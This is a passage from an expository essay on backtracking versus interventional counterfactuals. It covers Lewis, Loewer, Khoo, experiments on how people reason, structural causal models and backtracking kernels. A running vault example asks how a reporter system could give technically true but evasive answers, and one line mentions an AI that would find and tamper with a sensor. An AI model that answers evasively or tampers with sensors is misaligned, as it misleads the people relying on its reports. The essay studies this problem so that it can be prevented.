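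The comet is much like an inspection that somebody has to schedule, because both need a long run-up, and people who see them coming get out of the way. Dorr thinks we could accept the evacuation and call the original statement false, but that we don't have to. We can hold fixed the laws and the approximate history of the Earth, including what the astronomers observed, and let only the comet's path differ. That requires some strange coincidences, such as air molecules that deflect the comet's light whenever an astronomer looks, but it breaks no law. In the vault case, we can likewise let the inspection happen while holding fixed what the thief heard from her friend, so that she comes, as she actually did. The laws don't determine what we hold fixed, so even somebody who allows no miracles can give the owner the answer he wants by holding the right things fixed.

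### Probabilities in place of miracles

Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, also does without miracles, but he uses physics to explain why the past stays fixed. He starts from Albert's law that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, and adds a uniform probability distribution over all the microscopic states that fit that beginning. Together with the dynamical laws, these assign a probability to anything that could happen. He also uses macrostates, which specify quantities such as temperature and density in each small region of space but not the particles' exact positions.

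Loewer's basic case is a decision. He treats a decision as an event in the brain that is too small to show up in the macrostate, so that several decisions are compatible with the same macrostate M(t) at a time t. His rule is that "if I were to decide D at t, the probability of B would be x" is true when

P(B | M(t) and D) = x.

If somebody decides to bet on heads, for example, we take the large-scale state of the world at that moment, add the decision, and calculate the probability of winning, which is 0.5.

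The rule applies to past and future in the same way but gives different results for each. Small differences in a brain can lead to large differences in what happens next, but they barely change the probability of earlier large-scale events, because those events have left records in the macrostate that we are holding fixed. A footprint on a beach makes it probable that somebody walked there, whatever anyone now decides. Even so, if Nixon had pressed the button, the past would certainly have been different in some microscopic respects. Loewer argues that this gives Nixon no control over the past, because control would require him to know which microscopic facts go with which decision.

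On the night of the theft, the macrostate just before midnight includes an empty pedestal. If we add the owner's decision to walk over and look, the probability that he finds it empty stays close to one. On the night of the fever, the same calculation gives a probability close to zero. These are the results the owner needs, and they do not depend on any ranking of miracles.

For antecedents that are not decisions, Loewer goes back to the latest time t′ at which an event about as probable as a decision could have turned the actual course of events towards the antecedent A. He then calculates P(B | A and M(t′)). He presents this as a first attempt and points out problems. Suppose a camper dropped a cigarette that nearly started a forest fire, and we ask what would have happened if there had been a fire at noon. The cigarette would probably have started it, even if something else could have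 done so later. The vault raises another problem. If the doors open only for scheduled visits, t′ falls before the thief has heard from her friend. The macrostate at t′ then contains no theft, and the antecedent now requires a scheduled inspection, so the calculation makes it highly probable that the diamond is safe, which is again an evasive answer.

The philosopher Paul Horwich complained that Lewis's priorities were so baroque that it was a mystery why anyone would have evolved a concept that followed them. Loewer builds his theory on objective probability instead of similarity between worlds, and still does so in his *New Probabilistic Account of Counterfactuals* (2023). He can explain why people would have such a concept, because his counterfactuals track the probabilities that matter when people choose what to do, and people whose beliefs match those probabilities are more likely to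 get what they want. But the owner has no choice to make about last night, so a concept suited to choosing need not be the one he wants.

### How a conversation moves the past

None of this explains why ordinary speakers, who have no view about determinism, sometimes imagine large differences in the recent past when they consider a counterfactual. *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited* (Khoo 2017) attributes this to the way people interpret one another.

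His main example adapts Jackson's case of the window and the safety net. Your friend Smith steps back from the edge of a high roof, and you say with relief that if he had jumped, he would have died. Beth replies that Smith was rational, wanted to live and could see what was below, so if he had jumped, there would already have been a net, and he would have lived.

Your relief still makes sense even though Beth has a decent argument, and Khoo takes this as evidence that people hold the past fixed by default. He also notices how Beth gets her listeners to backtrack. She first says that there would already have been a net, and then that Smith would have lived. Philosophers' examples of backtracking nearly always include such a preliminary claim about what would have come before the antecedent.

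On Khoo's theory, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all of a set of possible histories. These histories make the antecedent true and branch off from the actual one at some past time, which Schwarz would call the fork time. After the branch, they keep the actual causal connections and any later facts that are salient in the conversation and would have come about in the same way. Suppose Joe pushes a button that makes a machine flip a coin, Sue bets on heads, and the coin lands tails. If Sue had bet on tails, she would have won, because her bet does not change how the coin came to land. But we can't say that the coin would still have landed tails if Sue had pushed the button instead of Joe.

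The context determines the point at which the histories branch. If they branch just before Smith would have jumped, there is already no net, and he dies. If they branch earlier, there may or may not be a net. Beth has just stressed that Smith was rational, wanted to live and could see the ground. With those facts held fixed, he jumps only if there is a net.

Khoo argues that people prefer a late branch because they assume that others are trying to speak truly. A later branch leaves fewer possible histories, and a claim about all of them is more likely to be true when there are fewer. Beth's remark about the net overrides this preference, because the remark could not be true if the histories branched after it was settled that there was no net. Her listeners therefore move the branch back, and they leave it there when she goes on to say that Smith would have lived.

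The branch can move back more than once. A says that Smith would have enjoyed a party because all his friends were there. B replies that Smith would have gone only if Sue had gone, that Sue would have gone only to an eighties party, and that Smith hates those. A answers that Smith would have known the theme, so he would have gone only if he had liked eighties parties. A concludes again that Smith would have enjoyed the party, but this claim means something different from the first.

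Suppose the reporter tells the owner only, "You would have found the diamond." Khoo points out that listeners do not give up the default reading merely because a sentence would be false on it. They look for another reading when they think the speaker knows the sentence is false on the default reading. The owner doesn't know about the theft, so he has no reason to look for another reading. On Khoo's account, he will therefore give the answer its default reading and conclude that his diamond is safe.

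Backtracking is also easy to block if you know the right fact. If Beth had begun by saying that there was nothing below Smith to break his fall, it would have been odd to add that if he had jumped, there would have been a net. Similarly, somebody who had just said that the thief came at ten could hardly go on to say that she would have stayed at home. But the owner can't block backtracking this way, because whether the thief came is what the owner is trying to find out.

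### What people do in experiments

Psychologists have tested how readily people backtrack, mostly with imaginary machines. In experiments published by Lance Rips in 2010, people answered questions such as "If component C were not operating, would component A be operating?", where A was one of C's causes. On a purely interventional reading, C being off is no evidence about A. According to the summary in *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals* (Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman, 2014), people often changed their answer about A anyway, and how often they did so depended on the wording. Rips and Brian Edwards found in 2013 that people backtracked less when the machine's causes produced their effects only some of the time. A model by Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp fits the published data well by letting background conditions change to an adjustable degree.

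These questions were directly about causes, which may have prompted people to think about causes. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) therefore varied the order of the questions. It used a machine in which component A makes both B and C operate, and either B or C is enough to make D operate. All four are operating, and the question is whether D would have operated if B had not.

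If we switch off B and leave everything else alone, C keeps D going, so the answer is yes. If we backtrack, B would have been off because A was off. Then C would have been off too, and so would D, so the answer is no. One group answered the question about D first, then the questions about C and A. The other group started with A, the cause of B, and came to D last. With yes scored as 1, unsure as 0 and no as −1, Khoo reports that the average answer about D was 0.5 in the group that started with D and 0 in the group that started with A. A difference of that size would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). Judging from the statistical test, there were about eighty participants.

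So people backtrack more about an effect if they have just thought about the cause of the antecedent, as Khoo's theory predicts. The second group's answers averaged 0 but varied widely (the standard deviation was 0.88), which suggests that only some of its members backtracked. Gerstenberg and colleagues conclude that people reason about such systems locally, but that they also backtrack spontaneously in some situations.

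Han and colleagues proposed that when somebody asserts a counterfactual, listeners backtrack if, and only if, they need to do so to make the statement true. Suppose John is at a birthday party and Abby says, "If John weren't drinking alcohol, then he wouldn't have brought a gift." Drinking does not cause people to bring gifts, so the remark makes sense only if we imagine that John is not at the party. We don't need to imagine this for "If John weren't drinking alcohol, then he wouldn't act wildly," because drinking can directly cause wild behaviour.

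Han and colleagues showed people online seven pairs of this kind and asked whether the speaker wanted the listener to assume that the common cause, here the party, was absent. Across the 128 people analysed, the average score for saying yes was 39 for remarks of the first type and 30 for the second. The difference was reliable but modest, and "yes" was the less common answer even where the hypothesis predicts backtracking. A check with 109 other people found no sign that a weaker link between the common cause and the consequent in the second type explained the results.

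Their next experiment is the most similar to the vault case. 37 students read about a machine in which A causes both B and C, and nothing is operating. They were given the sentence "If B were operating, then C would be operating," and judged whether A would be operating. About 68 per cent said yes. Another 36 students read about a machine in which B also causes C directly, so A did not need to change. About 36 per cent of them said yes, which is lower but still does not fit the "only if" half of the hypothesis very well.

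The first machine has the same causal structure as the vault if A is the schedule, B is the inspection and C is the thief's staying at home. The statement the students read then becomes "if there had been an inspection, the thief would have stayed at home." Most of them accepted a change in the cause to make such a statement true. An owner who trusts his reporter might well do the same, and so imagine a night with a different schedule. This is an extrapolation, since the students were reasoning about an abstract device and had nothing at stake.

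A last experiment, with 97 people, used effects that have more than one cause. Abby says that if she were buying a certain toy, it would mean that her son's birthday was approaching. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave an average of 3.45 to the idea that she was asking her listener to assume that the toy was available, which it must be for her to buy it. They gave only 1.95 to the idea that she was asking her listener to assume that it was Christmas, a rival reason to buy it. When Abby instead mentioned a consequence, that her son would have been happy if she had bought the toy, the average for availability was 2.92. People seem to add only the earlier conditions that a statement needs.

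In *Dropping things*, Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people learn to reason forwards from a change. They showed 480 children and 90 adults in the United States scenes in which Granny drops two objects, two people catch them, and only one catcher can get a thank-you sticker. In the hardest version, the objects are the same, and the picture shows only after the catch that one would have landed on a carton of eggs and the other on the floor. To choose well, a child has to imagine that nobody caught the objects, while leaving the drop and the eggs as they were. Children did better than chance from about the age of five. This fits Khoo's view that people leave the past alone by default, but nothing in these scenes would tempt anyone to backtrack, so the study can't show how strong the default is.

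### Which reading does the owner's question invite?

The owner asks what he would have found if he had inspected the vault at midnight. His question is about an effect of the inspection and does not mention its causes. Both Khoo's theory and the order of questions in Gerstenberg's experiment suggest that most people would take it in the interventional sense, with the evening's events left as they were.

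A slightly longer conversation could change that. A careful owner might first ask "How would an inspection have come about?" or "Would anyone have known about it in advance?" These are reasonable security questions, but they draw his attention to the schedule, much as asking about A first did in the experiment. If he then asks what he would have found, he is more likely to accept an answer about a night when the thief stayed home. Asking "What would have to have been true for me to find the diamond?" invites backtracking even more explicitly.

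Wording and order are therefore a weak basis for deciding what the reporter should answer, and the purpose of the question is a better one. The philosopher James Woodward, whose interventions we met as an alternative to Lewis's miracles, holds that backtracking and interventional readings suit different circumstances. The evidential use, one of the two that Fernandes separates, concerns what is probable in a hypothetical scenario in which the antecedent is still as unsettled as possible. That would suit an owner who wanted to know whether regular inspections deter thieves, since "she would have stayed at home" is good news for him and a reason to schedule more inspections.

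The owner can't learn whether he still has a diamond from a scenario in which the evening is still unsettled, because that depends on how the evening turned out. He needs the imagined inspection to leave the theft, or the absence of a theft, as it was. This is true even if he has just been talking about the schedule, and even if he would accept the other answer as true. When the conversation favors one answer and his purpose requires another, the reporter should give the answer that serves his purpose.

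## How do causal models separate the two readings?

To make a reporter answer in the interventional sense, we need a definition of that sense precise enough for a machine to compute the answer. Judea Pearl provided one using structural causal models. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a general definition of the backtracking reading in the same framework. With both definitions in the same notation, we can see exactly where the two answers about the diamond differ.

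### The firing squad

A structural causal model is a set of equations relating variables. The values of background variables come from outside the model, and every other variable has one equation that determines its value from its direct causes and background variables. If no variable causes itself, even indirectly, the background values determine all the others.

In an example of Pearl's, a court decides whether to order an execution. If it does, a captain signals to two riflemen, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. One bullet would have been enough. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, we get four equations:

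C := U, A := C, B := C, D := A or B

Here U is the court's order, C is the captain's signal, A and B are the riflemen's shots, and D is the prisoner's death. The sign := gives the direction of causation. The signal makes rifleman A shoot, but an accidental shot from his rifle would not make the captain signal.

An intervention deletes one variable's equation and sets the variable to a chosen value. Pearl writes do(A = 0) for the intervention that stops rifleman A from shooting. This intervention replaces A := C with A := 0 and leaves the other three equations unchanged.

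Suppose the court gave the order and the prisoner is dead. What would have happened if A had not shot? The equations have the same structure as those for the machine in Gerstenberg's experiment, so the two readings give different answers here too. On the interventional reading, only A fails to shoot, perhaps because he disobeys or his rifle jams. B still shoots, so the prisoner is dead. On the backtracking reading, all four equations still hold, so A doesn't shoot only if there is no order. B then doesn't shoot either, and the prisoner is alive.

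We can write the vault in the same way. Let S be an entry in the inspection schedule, I an inspection at midnight, T a visit from the thief, and E an empty pedestal:

S := U_S, I := S, T := 1 − S, E := T

On the night of the theft, U_S is 0, so there is no inspection, the thief comes and the pedestal is empty. The intervention do(I = 1) adds an inspector but leaves the schedule blank, so the thief still comes and the inspector finds the pedestal empty. If we instead keep the equation I := S, an inspection requires an entry in the schedule, so T is 0 and the inspector finds the diamond.

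### Infer, replace, predict

In these examples we knew the background. Usually we have to work it out from what happened, so Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background values from the observed facts. If the facts leave several possibilities open, give each a probability.
2. Action: replace the antecedent's equation with the value that the antecedent specifies.
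3. Prediction: run the altered equations on the inferred background values.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses ordinary numbers:

X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y, Z := X + Y + U_Z

Before we observe anything, each background variable follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We then observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and ask what would have happened if Y had been 3.

Abduction gives U_X = 1. Since Y is 2 and X contributes 1 of that, U_Y = 1. X and Y contribute 3 to Z, but Z is 2, so U_Z = −1. In the action step, we replace the second equation with Y := 3. Prediction then gives X = 1 and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. X stays the same because it is a cause of Y, and Z rises by one because it is an effect of Y.

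The counterfactual differs from learning that Y is 3 in a new case about which we know nothing else. A high Y is evidence of a high X, so we would expect X to be about 1.5 and Z about 4.5. The counterfactual also differs from setting Y to 3 in a new case, where X would still average 0. Only the counterfactual keeps the background values of the case we observed.

### Keeping every equation

To backtrack, we keep the equation Y := X + U_Y. With a prime to mark values in the imagined world, the antecedent becomes X′ + U′_Y = 3. In the actual world the sum was 2, so at least one of the two terms has to be larger. There are many ways to do this:

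| What changes | U′_X | U′_Y | U′_Z | X′ | Z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U_Y | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Only U_X | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If U_Y alone changes, X and Z have the same values as under the intervention. If U_X changes, X changes too, and Z rises further because X affects Z directly as well as through Y. Each row satisfies all three equations, as do infinitely many others, so the equations alone don't determine what Z would have been.

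To choose among the rows, or to average over them, we need to know which alternative backgrounds count as close to the actual one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues put this information into a backtracking kernel. For every actual background u, the kernel k(u′ | u) gives a probability to each imagined background u′. Their procedure again has three steps:

1. Infer both worlds jointly. Start with the probability P(u) × k(u′ | u) for each pair of backgrounds. Keep only the pairs in which u produces the observed facts and u′ produces the antecedent, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
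2. Drop the actual background by adding up the probabilities of all pairs that share the same u′.
3. Predict by running the unchanged equations on the remaining distribution over u′.

Pearl's procedure changes an equation between the two worlds and keeps their background the same, whereas the backtracking procedure keeps the equations and changes the background. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) illustrates the difference with a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can use Pearl's procedure to work out whether the student would have passed if somebody had forced them to attend. The backtracking procedure is for working out whether they would have passed if we had observed them attending, which might also mean that they were a keener student.

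For the numerical example, von Kügelgen and colleagues choose a kernel that draws each imagined background value from a bell curve centred on the actual value. The variances σ_X², σ_Y² and σ_Z² say how freely each value may move. The observed facts fix the actual background at (1, 1, −1), and the antecedent requires U′_Y = 3 − U′_X. So a given U′_X moves U_X by U′_X − 1 and moves U_Y by 2 − U′_X. Its probability is therefore proportional to

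exp{ −(U′_X − 1)² / 2σ_X² − (2 − U′_X)² / 2σ_Y² }

This is the product of two bell curves, one centred on 1 and the other on 2. The result is a bell curve whose mean lies between them, nearer to the centre of the narrower one. If r = σ_X² / σ_Y², the means in the imagined world are

X′ = 1 + r/(1 + r) and Z′ = 3 + r/(1 + r)

When U_X can hardly vary, r is close to 0 and the means approach 1 and 3, which is the interventional answer. When U_Y can hardly vary, r is very large and the means approach 2 and 4. When both can vary equally, r is 1 and the means are 1.5 and 3.5.

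These values are only means. X′ has variance σ_X²/(1 + r), and Z′ has that variance plus σ_Z². The σ_Z² term is odd, because U_Z has no influence on Y and doesn't need to change for Y to equal 3. The kernel redraws U_Z anyway, which adds uncertainty to Z′ even though we knew the actual background exactly. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, a paper on limiting what may change, criticizes full backtracking for the same reason.

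### Choosing a kernel

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest three properties that a kernel might have. The first is a preference for closeness, meaning the actual background is the most probable imagined one. The second is symmetry, meaning a move from u to u′ is as probable as a move from u′ to u. The third is decomposability, meaning each background variable's imagined value depends only on that variable's actual value. A kernel can be built by choosing a distance d between backgrounds and making k(u′ | u) proportional to exp{−d(u′, u)}.

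They also mistakenly state that symmetry is equivalent to another attractive property, that imagined backgrounds have the same overall distribution as actual ones. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (Peña, 2026) shows that the two are not equivalent. Suppose a background variable is 0 with probability 0.8, and under the kernel its imagined value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the actual value. The kernel is symmetric, but the imagined value is 0 only half the time. The bell-curve kernel above is another counterexample, because it adds its own variance to that of the actual values. In the vault, a symmetric kernel could make inspections much more common on imagined nights than on real ones.

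An older kernel avoids this. Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, proposed it to model how people answer such questions. Each background variable keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise we redraw it from its ordinary distribution:

k(u′_j | u_j) = s · δ(u′_j = u_j) + (1 − s) · P(u′_j)

The term δ is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 otherwise. With s = 1, the background values in the imagined world are copied from the actual world, and with s = 0 they are redrawn independently. For any s in between, the overall distribution stays the same, because copied and redrawn values both follow it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues find the model too restrictive because it can only copy a value or redraw it, not shift it slightly. They suggest a kernel proportional to P(u′)^α · exp{−β d(u′, u)}, where α sets how much ordinary probability counts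 and β how much closeness to the actual values counts.

We can apply Lucas and Kemp's kernel to the vault if we add a second way for an inspection to happen. Suppose the office schedules an inspection on one night in ten. Independently, the owner wakes up and goes to look on impulse on one night in a hundred. The thief hears about scheduled inspections but not impulsive ones. On the night of the theft, neither kind occurs.

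Take s = 0.5. In the imagined world, the probability of a scheduled inspection is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of an impulse is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. At least one of them happens with probability 0.05475. Given an inspection, the probability that the office scheduled it is therefore 0.05/0.05475, or about 91 per cent. The thief stays at home in all those cases, so the answer to the owner is that he would very probably have found the diamond.

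Raising s keeps the imagined night closer to the actual one but does not fix this. At s = 0.99 the figure is still 91 per cent, because a higher s makes both kinds of inspection rarer in the same proportion. At s = 1 neither can happen, so there is no answer. To get "the pedestal would be empty", we have to treat the two variables differently. If the schedule keeps its value with probability 0.999 and the owner's impulse with probability 0.5, the probability that he finds the diamond falls to about 2 per cent, even though the facts of the night are the same.

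Peña reports a similar swing in a small numerical model where three fair coins set the background variables of a treatment, an intermediate variable and an outcome. The outcome rises by 1 on average when an intervention switches the treatment on, but under backtracking it rises by 0.25 with one kernel and 0.95 with another. The kernels differ only in how they redraw the outcome's background variable.

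Peña regards this dependence as an advantage. In his main example, a company wants to know how productivity would change if more employees worked from home. It could subsidise home offices, offer flexible childcare or change its commuting benefits. Each policy would change the employees' circumstances differently, so each has its own kernel. The company can then compare the results. But the owner of the vault is not choosing a policy. If he does not specify a kernel, whoever builds the reporter has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether the owner hears that his diamond would be there.

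### Antecedents with no solution

Pearl's procedure can always make the antecedent true, because it overwrites any equation that conflicts with it. Backtracking can't always do this, because it keeps the equations and changes only the background. If Y := X is an equation of the model, Y equals X under every background, so a question that supposes they differ has no backtracking answer.

This affects an obvious way of asking the question more carefully. In the first vault model, where inspections happen only if the office schedules them, the owner might ask, "What would I have found if I had inspected the vault with the schedule still blank?" He mentions the blank schedule to rule out the case where the thief hears about the inspection. The interventional answer is that the pedestal would be empty. The backtracking reading keeps the equation I := S, which makes an inspection with a blank schedule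 impossible, so the procedure returns nothing.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose a way to combine the readings. They give each variable a switch, which is itself a background variable. While the switch is in its normal position, the variable follows its usual equation. In any other position, the switch sets the variable to a value directly. For the inspection, this means

I := S if R = normal, and I := R otherwise

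In the actual world every switch is in its normal position. If we change only R to 1 and keep the rest of the background as it was, we get the interventional answer. If we leave the switches alone and change the rest of the background, we get a backtracking answer. Peña uses the same device and also considers mixtures, in which both the switches and the rest of the background change.

With switches in the model, an intervention is a change in one particular background variable, so the two readings differ only in which background variables may change. The same holds in a framework that starts from possible worlds. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes moving smoothly from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by fixing suitable variables.

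Switches also allow judgements between the two extremes. For the firing squad, we could compare how likely a rifleman is to disobey with how likely the court is to give no order. If these riflemen always obey, the lack of an order is the more plausible explanation of A's silence. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that a purely interventional reading also involves such a judgement, since it always implicitly assumes that the mechanism failed.

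### Chains and common causes

*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) describes a factory in which one stop signal halts two production lines. The signal has come and both lines have stopped. If line A had kept running, would line B have kept running too?

An intervention that keeps line A running leaves the signal on, so line B is still stopped. On the backtracking reading, A keeps running only if there was no signal, so B keeps running too.

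If we rewire the factory so that the signal reaches only line A, and B stops because A has stopped, the common-cause structure becomes a chain from the signal to A to B. An intervention that keeps A running now keeps B running too, so the interventional answer changes, but the backtracking answer stays the same.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if two models produce the same values from every background, they give the same backtracking answers under any kernel, even if their arrows point in different directions. This is because backtracking leaves the equations unchanged, so the answers depend only on the values that each background produces. In the simplest case, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or a background variable may set both. If X and Y always equal that background variable, we can't use backtracking questions to determine which model is right. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add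 that the philosopher Julian Reiss noticed the same limitation in counterfactuals about history.

If the thief runs away whenever she sees an inspector, the owner can protect the diamond with an unannounced inspection, but if she relies on her friend in the office, an unannounced inspection won't keep her away. "Had there been an inspection, the diamond would have been there" is true in both cases on the backtracking reading, but on the interventional reading it is true only if the inspector himself scares her off.

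Because backtracking answers require less knowledge of the causal structure, von Kügelgen and colleagues expect them to be easier to work out from data than interventional ones. They recommend backtracking counterfactuals for diagnosis, such as when someone wants to understand or contest a machine-learning model's decision.

### From equations to neural networks

Researchers have since developed ways to compute such answers for images and other complicated data. In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) use a neural network for each equation. They assume that each network is invertible in its background variable, so if we know a variable and its causes, we can run the network in reverse to recover the background value. They then look for a nearby background that makes the antecedent true and run the networks forward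 again.

One version of the method draws many such backgrounds at random, and another finds only the closest. Choosing the closest removes the oddity about U_Z, because changing a background variable that cannot help make the antecedent true would only add distance. Kladny and colleagues take a picture of a handwritten digit and ask how it would have looked if it had been brighter. Brighter digits in their data tend to have thicker strokes, and the digit in the answer is both brighter and thicker. If thickness causes brightness, an intervention on brightness would not have changed the thickness of the strokes.

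The closest alternative depends on how we measure distance. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) compares several methods on German credit data. A model rates a 24-year-old woman as a high risk for a loan of $4,308 over 48 months, and each method looks for a change that would make her a low risk. A method based on interventions shortens the loan to 32.8 months and changes nothing else. The method of Kladny and colleagues, which measures distance only between backgrounds, changes her age to 27.2 and the loan to $2,727 over 35.7 months. The method of Fatemi and colleagues, which also counts distance between the visible features, keeps her age at 24 and changes the loan to $4,087 over 33 months.

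They also prove that when the equations are invertible, one of the backtracking solutions is always the interventional answer. They start with the world that the intervention produces, run the original equations in reverse to find a background that would have produced it, and use that background for backtracking. In the numerical example, the intervention gives X = 1, Y = 3 and Z = 3. Running the equations in reverse gives the background (1, 2, −1), which is the row of the table where only U_Y changes.

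So in such models the owner's preferred answer is among the backtracking answers, and a suitable kernel could select it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that this answer is the most probable. With r = 1 in the numerical example, the most probable value of Z is 3.5, not 3. The theorem also doesn't apply to the firing squad, where rifleman A has no background variable of his own, so no court order makes the captain signal while A holds his fire.

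Liu and colleagues measured how often this problem arises in three artificial models whose equations are not invertible. They computed interventional answers and checked what share of them the unchanged equations could have produced. The shares were 100, 88 and 0 per cent, so in the last model no background would give the interventional answer under the unchanged equations.

Liu and colleagues' own method handles cases where the observed facts leave the background uncertain. For example, if Z := U² and we observe Z = 4, U may be 2 or −2. Abduction then gives a distribution over backgrounds, and their method changes it as little as possible to make the antecedent true. They use optimal transport, which finds how to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement, measured here by squared distance. They prove that the best plan moves each possible background to the nearest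 one that satisfies the antecedent.

A variant also requires the imagined background variables to be independent of one another, as the actual ones were before anyone observed anything. This can change the answer. In one example, the basic method gives two outcomes equal probability, while the variant gives only one outcome.

Liu and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to choose a kernel in advance, because answers are so sensitive to that choice. They also prove that for any single question, some kernel in the framework of von Kügelgen and colleagues would give the same result, although different questions may need different kernels. The distance still has to be chosen, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is a modelling decision. In the numerical example, the nearest background to (1, 1, −1) that makes Y equal 3 is (1.5, 1.5, −1), so Z would have been 3.5. If we had measured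 U_X in different units, a different background would have been nearest.

Choosing the smallest change does not identify the interventional answer in the vault case either. On the night of the theft, the schedule is blank and the owner is asleep. We can get an inspection by changing either the schedule or the owner's impulse from 0 to 1. The two changes are the same size, but the owner finds the diamond if we change the schedule and an empty pedestal if we change his impulse.

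## How much does a backtracking answer reveal about what happened?

When every inspection had to be scheduled, the backtracking answer was the same on the night of the theft and the night of the fever. If some inspections are unannounced, the answer becomes a probability. That probability may differ between the two nights, in which case the owner can learn something from it about what happened.

A small model lets us compare the two nights. The model and its probabilities are only illustrative. It has three background variables, which are independent of one another:

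- W = 1 if somebody wants to rob the vault that night and is well enough to do it (probability 0.1).
- S = 1 if the office has scheduled an inspection (probability 0.2).
- N = 1 if there is an unannounced spot check (probability 0.05).

Two equations determine whether there is an inspection, I, and a theft, T:

I := S or N, T := W and not S

The thief hears about scheduled inspections but not about spot checks. As before, she comes at ten and is gone by midnight, so an inspector who arrives at midnight finds whatever she left behind.

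Nobody inspected the vault last night, so the owner knows that S and N were both 0, but he does not know W. W is 1 on the night of the theft and 0 on the night of the fever.

### The same question on two nights

On the interventional reading, we set I to 1 and leave the background as it was. The schedule is still blank, so a theft occurs if and only if W is 1. The inspector finds the diamond with probability 0 on the night of the theft and probability 1 on the night of the fever.

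For the backtracking reading, we can use the kernel of Lucas and Kemp again, this time with s = 0.9, so there is a 10 per cent chance that we redraw any given background variable. Since S and N were both 0, the probabilities that they are 1 on the imagined night are

P(S′ = 1) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

P(N′ = 1) = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

The probability of at least one kind of inspection is 1 − 0.98 × 0.995 = 0.0249. We keep only the imagined nights with an inspection, because the question supposes that there was one. The share of those nights on which the schedule is blank and the inspection is a spot check is

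0.98 × 0.005 / 0.0249 = 0.197

On the other 80 per cent, the office scheduled the inspection and the thief stays at home.

A spot check finds the pedestal empty only if there is a would-be thief on the imagined night. W has no influence on inspections, so supposing an inspection does not change its probability, which comes from the kernel alone. After a night with a would-be thief, it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. After a night without one, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that the inspector finds the diamond is therefore

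Night of the theft: 1 − 0.197 × 0.91 = 0.821

Night of the fever: 1 − 0.197 × 0.01 = 0.998

If we remove spot checks from the model, the office has scheduled every imagined inspection, and both probabilities are exactly 1.

If the owner asks for a yes or no, the reporter gives the more probable answer. The reporter answers "yes, you would have found the diamond" under the backtracking reading on both nights, with or without spot checks.

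### Measuring the loss

We can measure how much the owner learns in bits, the unit of information theory. One bit is the uncertainty of somebody waiting for the result of a fair coin toss. The owner is less uncertain than that, because he knows that thieves come on only one uninspected night in ten. His uncertainty is

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

An interventional yes or no removes all of the asker's uncertainty about whether a theft occurred. After a backtracking "yes", the probability of a theft is still 0.1, because he would have heard "yes" whether or not there was one.

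The form of the answer matters, however. If the reporter gave the exact probability, the owner could compare 0.821 with 0.998 and work out that there had been a theft. The reporter might also pick one imagined night at random, in proportion to its probability, and describe what the inspector finds on that night. The owner would then learn a little on average:

| Answer | Night of the theft | Night of the fever | Bits learned |
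|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional yes or no | No | Yes | 0.469 |
| Backtracking yes or no | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Backtracking, one imagined night at random | Yes, with probability 0.821 | Yes, with probability 0.998 | 0.053 |
| Backtracking, exact probability | 0.821 | 0.998 | 0.469 |

The last row assumes that the owner knows the model and the kernel. If spot checks take place on only one night in ten thousand, the exact probability for the night of the theft is 0.9996, which is higher than the 0.998 that indicated a safe night when spot checks were more common. An owner who does not know how often spot checks happen could easily mistake 0.9996 for a sign of safety. If there are no spot checks, the exact probability is 1 on both nights, so even an owner who knows everything about the model learns nothing from it.

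More precisely, an answer is evasive about a fact if it is true on some reading of the question but removes little or none of the asker's uncertainty about that fact. Whether an answer is evasive therefore depends on what the asker already knows and on which fact is in question. An answer that is evasive about the diamond might be informative about the thief. There is no sharp boundary for "little", but the random answer in the table removes only about 11 per cent of the owner's uncertainty, which is still little for a question with a simple answer.

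### What makes the answer evasive?

In the model, the backtracking answer is evasive because three conditions hold together:

1. Inspections usually have causes that somebody can find out about in advance.
2. The thief responds to those causes.
3. The answer is allowed to change them.

The problem is different if the thief reacts to the inspector after he arrives, because her reaction is then an effect of the inspection and so affects the interventional answer too. The same problem arises in the Alignment Research Center's example of a sensor that an AI would have found and tampered with.

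Suppose the office stops scheduling inspections, so that every inspection is a spot check, and nothing else changes. The backtracking probability of finding the diamond becomes 0.09 on the night of the theft and 0.99 on the night of the fever. The reporter now answers "no" after the theft and "yes" after the fever, so the owner learns everything he wanted to know.

The probability on the night of the theft is 0.09 instead of 0 because the kernel sometimes removes the thief. Lucas and Kemp have a similar result in an example where frying bacon sets off a smoke alarm. Suppose we cooked bacon and the alarm went off. With s = 0.5, if somebody had disabled the alarm, the probability that we would still have cooked bacon is 0.95 instead of 1, because the kernel occasionally redraws whether anyone cooks. If we had only observed that the alarm was silent, the probability is 0.487, because the silence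 is then evidence that nobody cooked. So even when the antecedent is imposed, other facts can change if the kernel redraws them.

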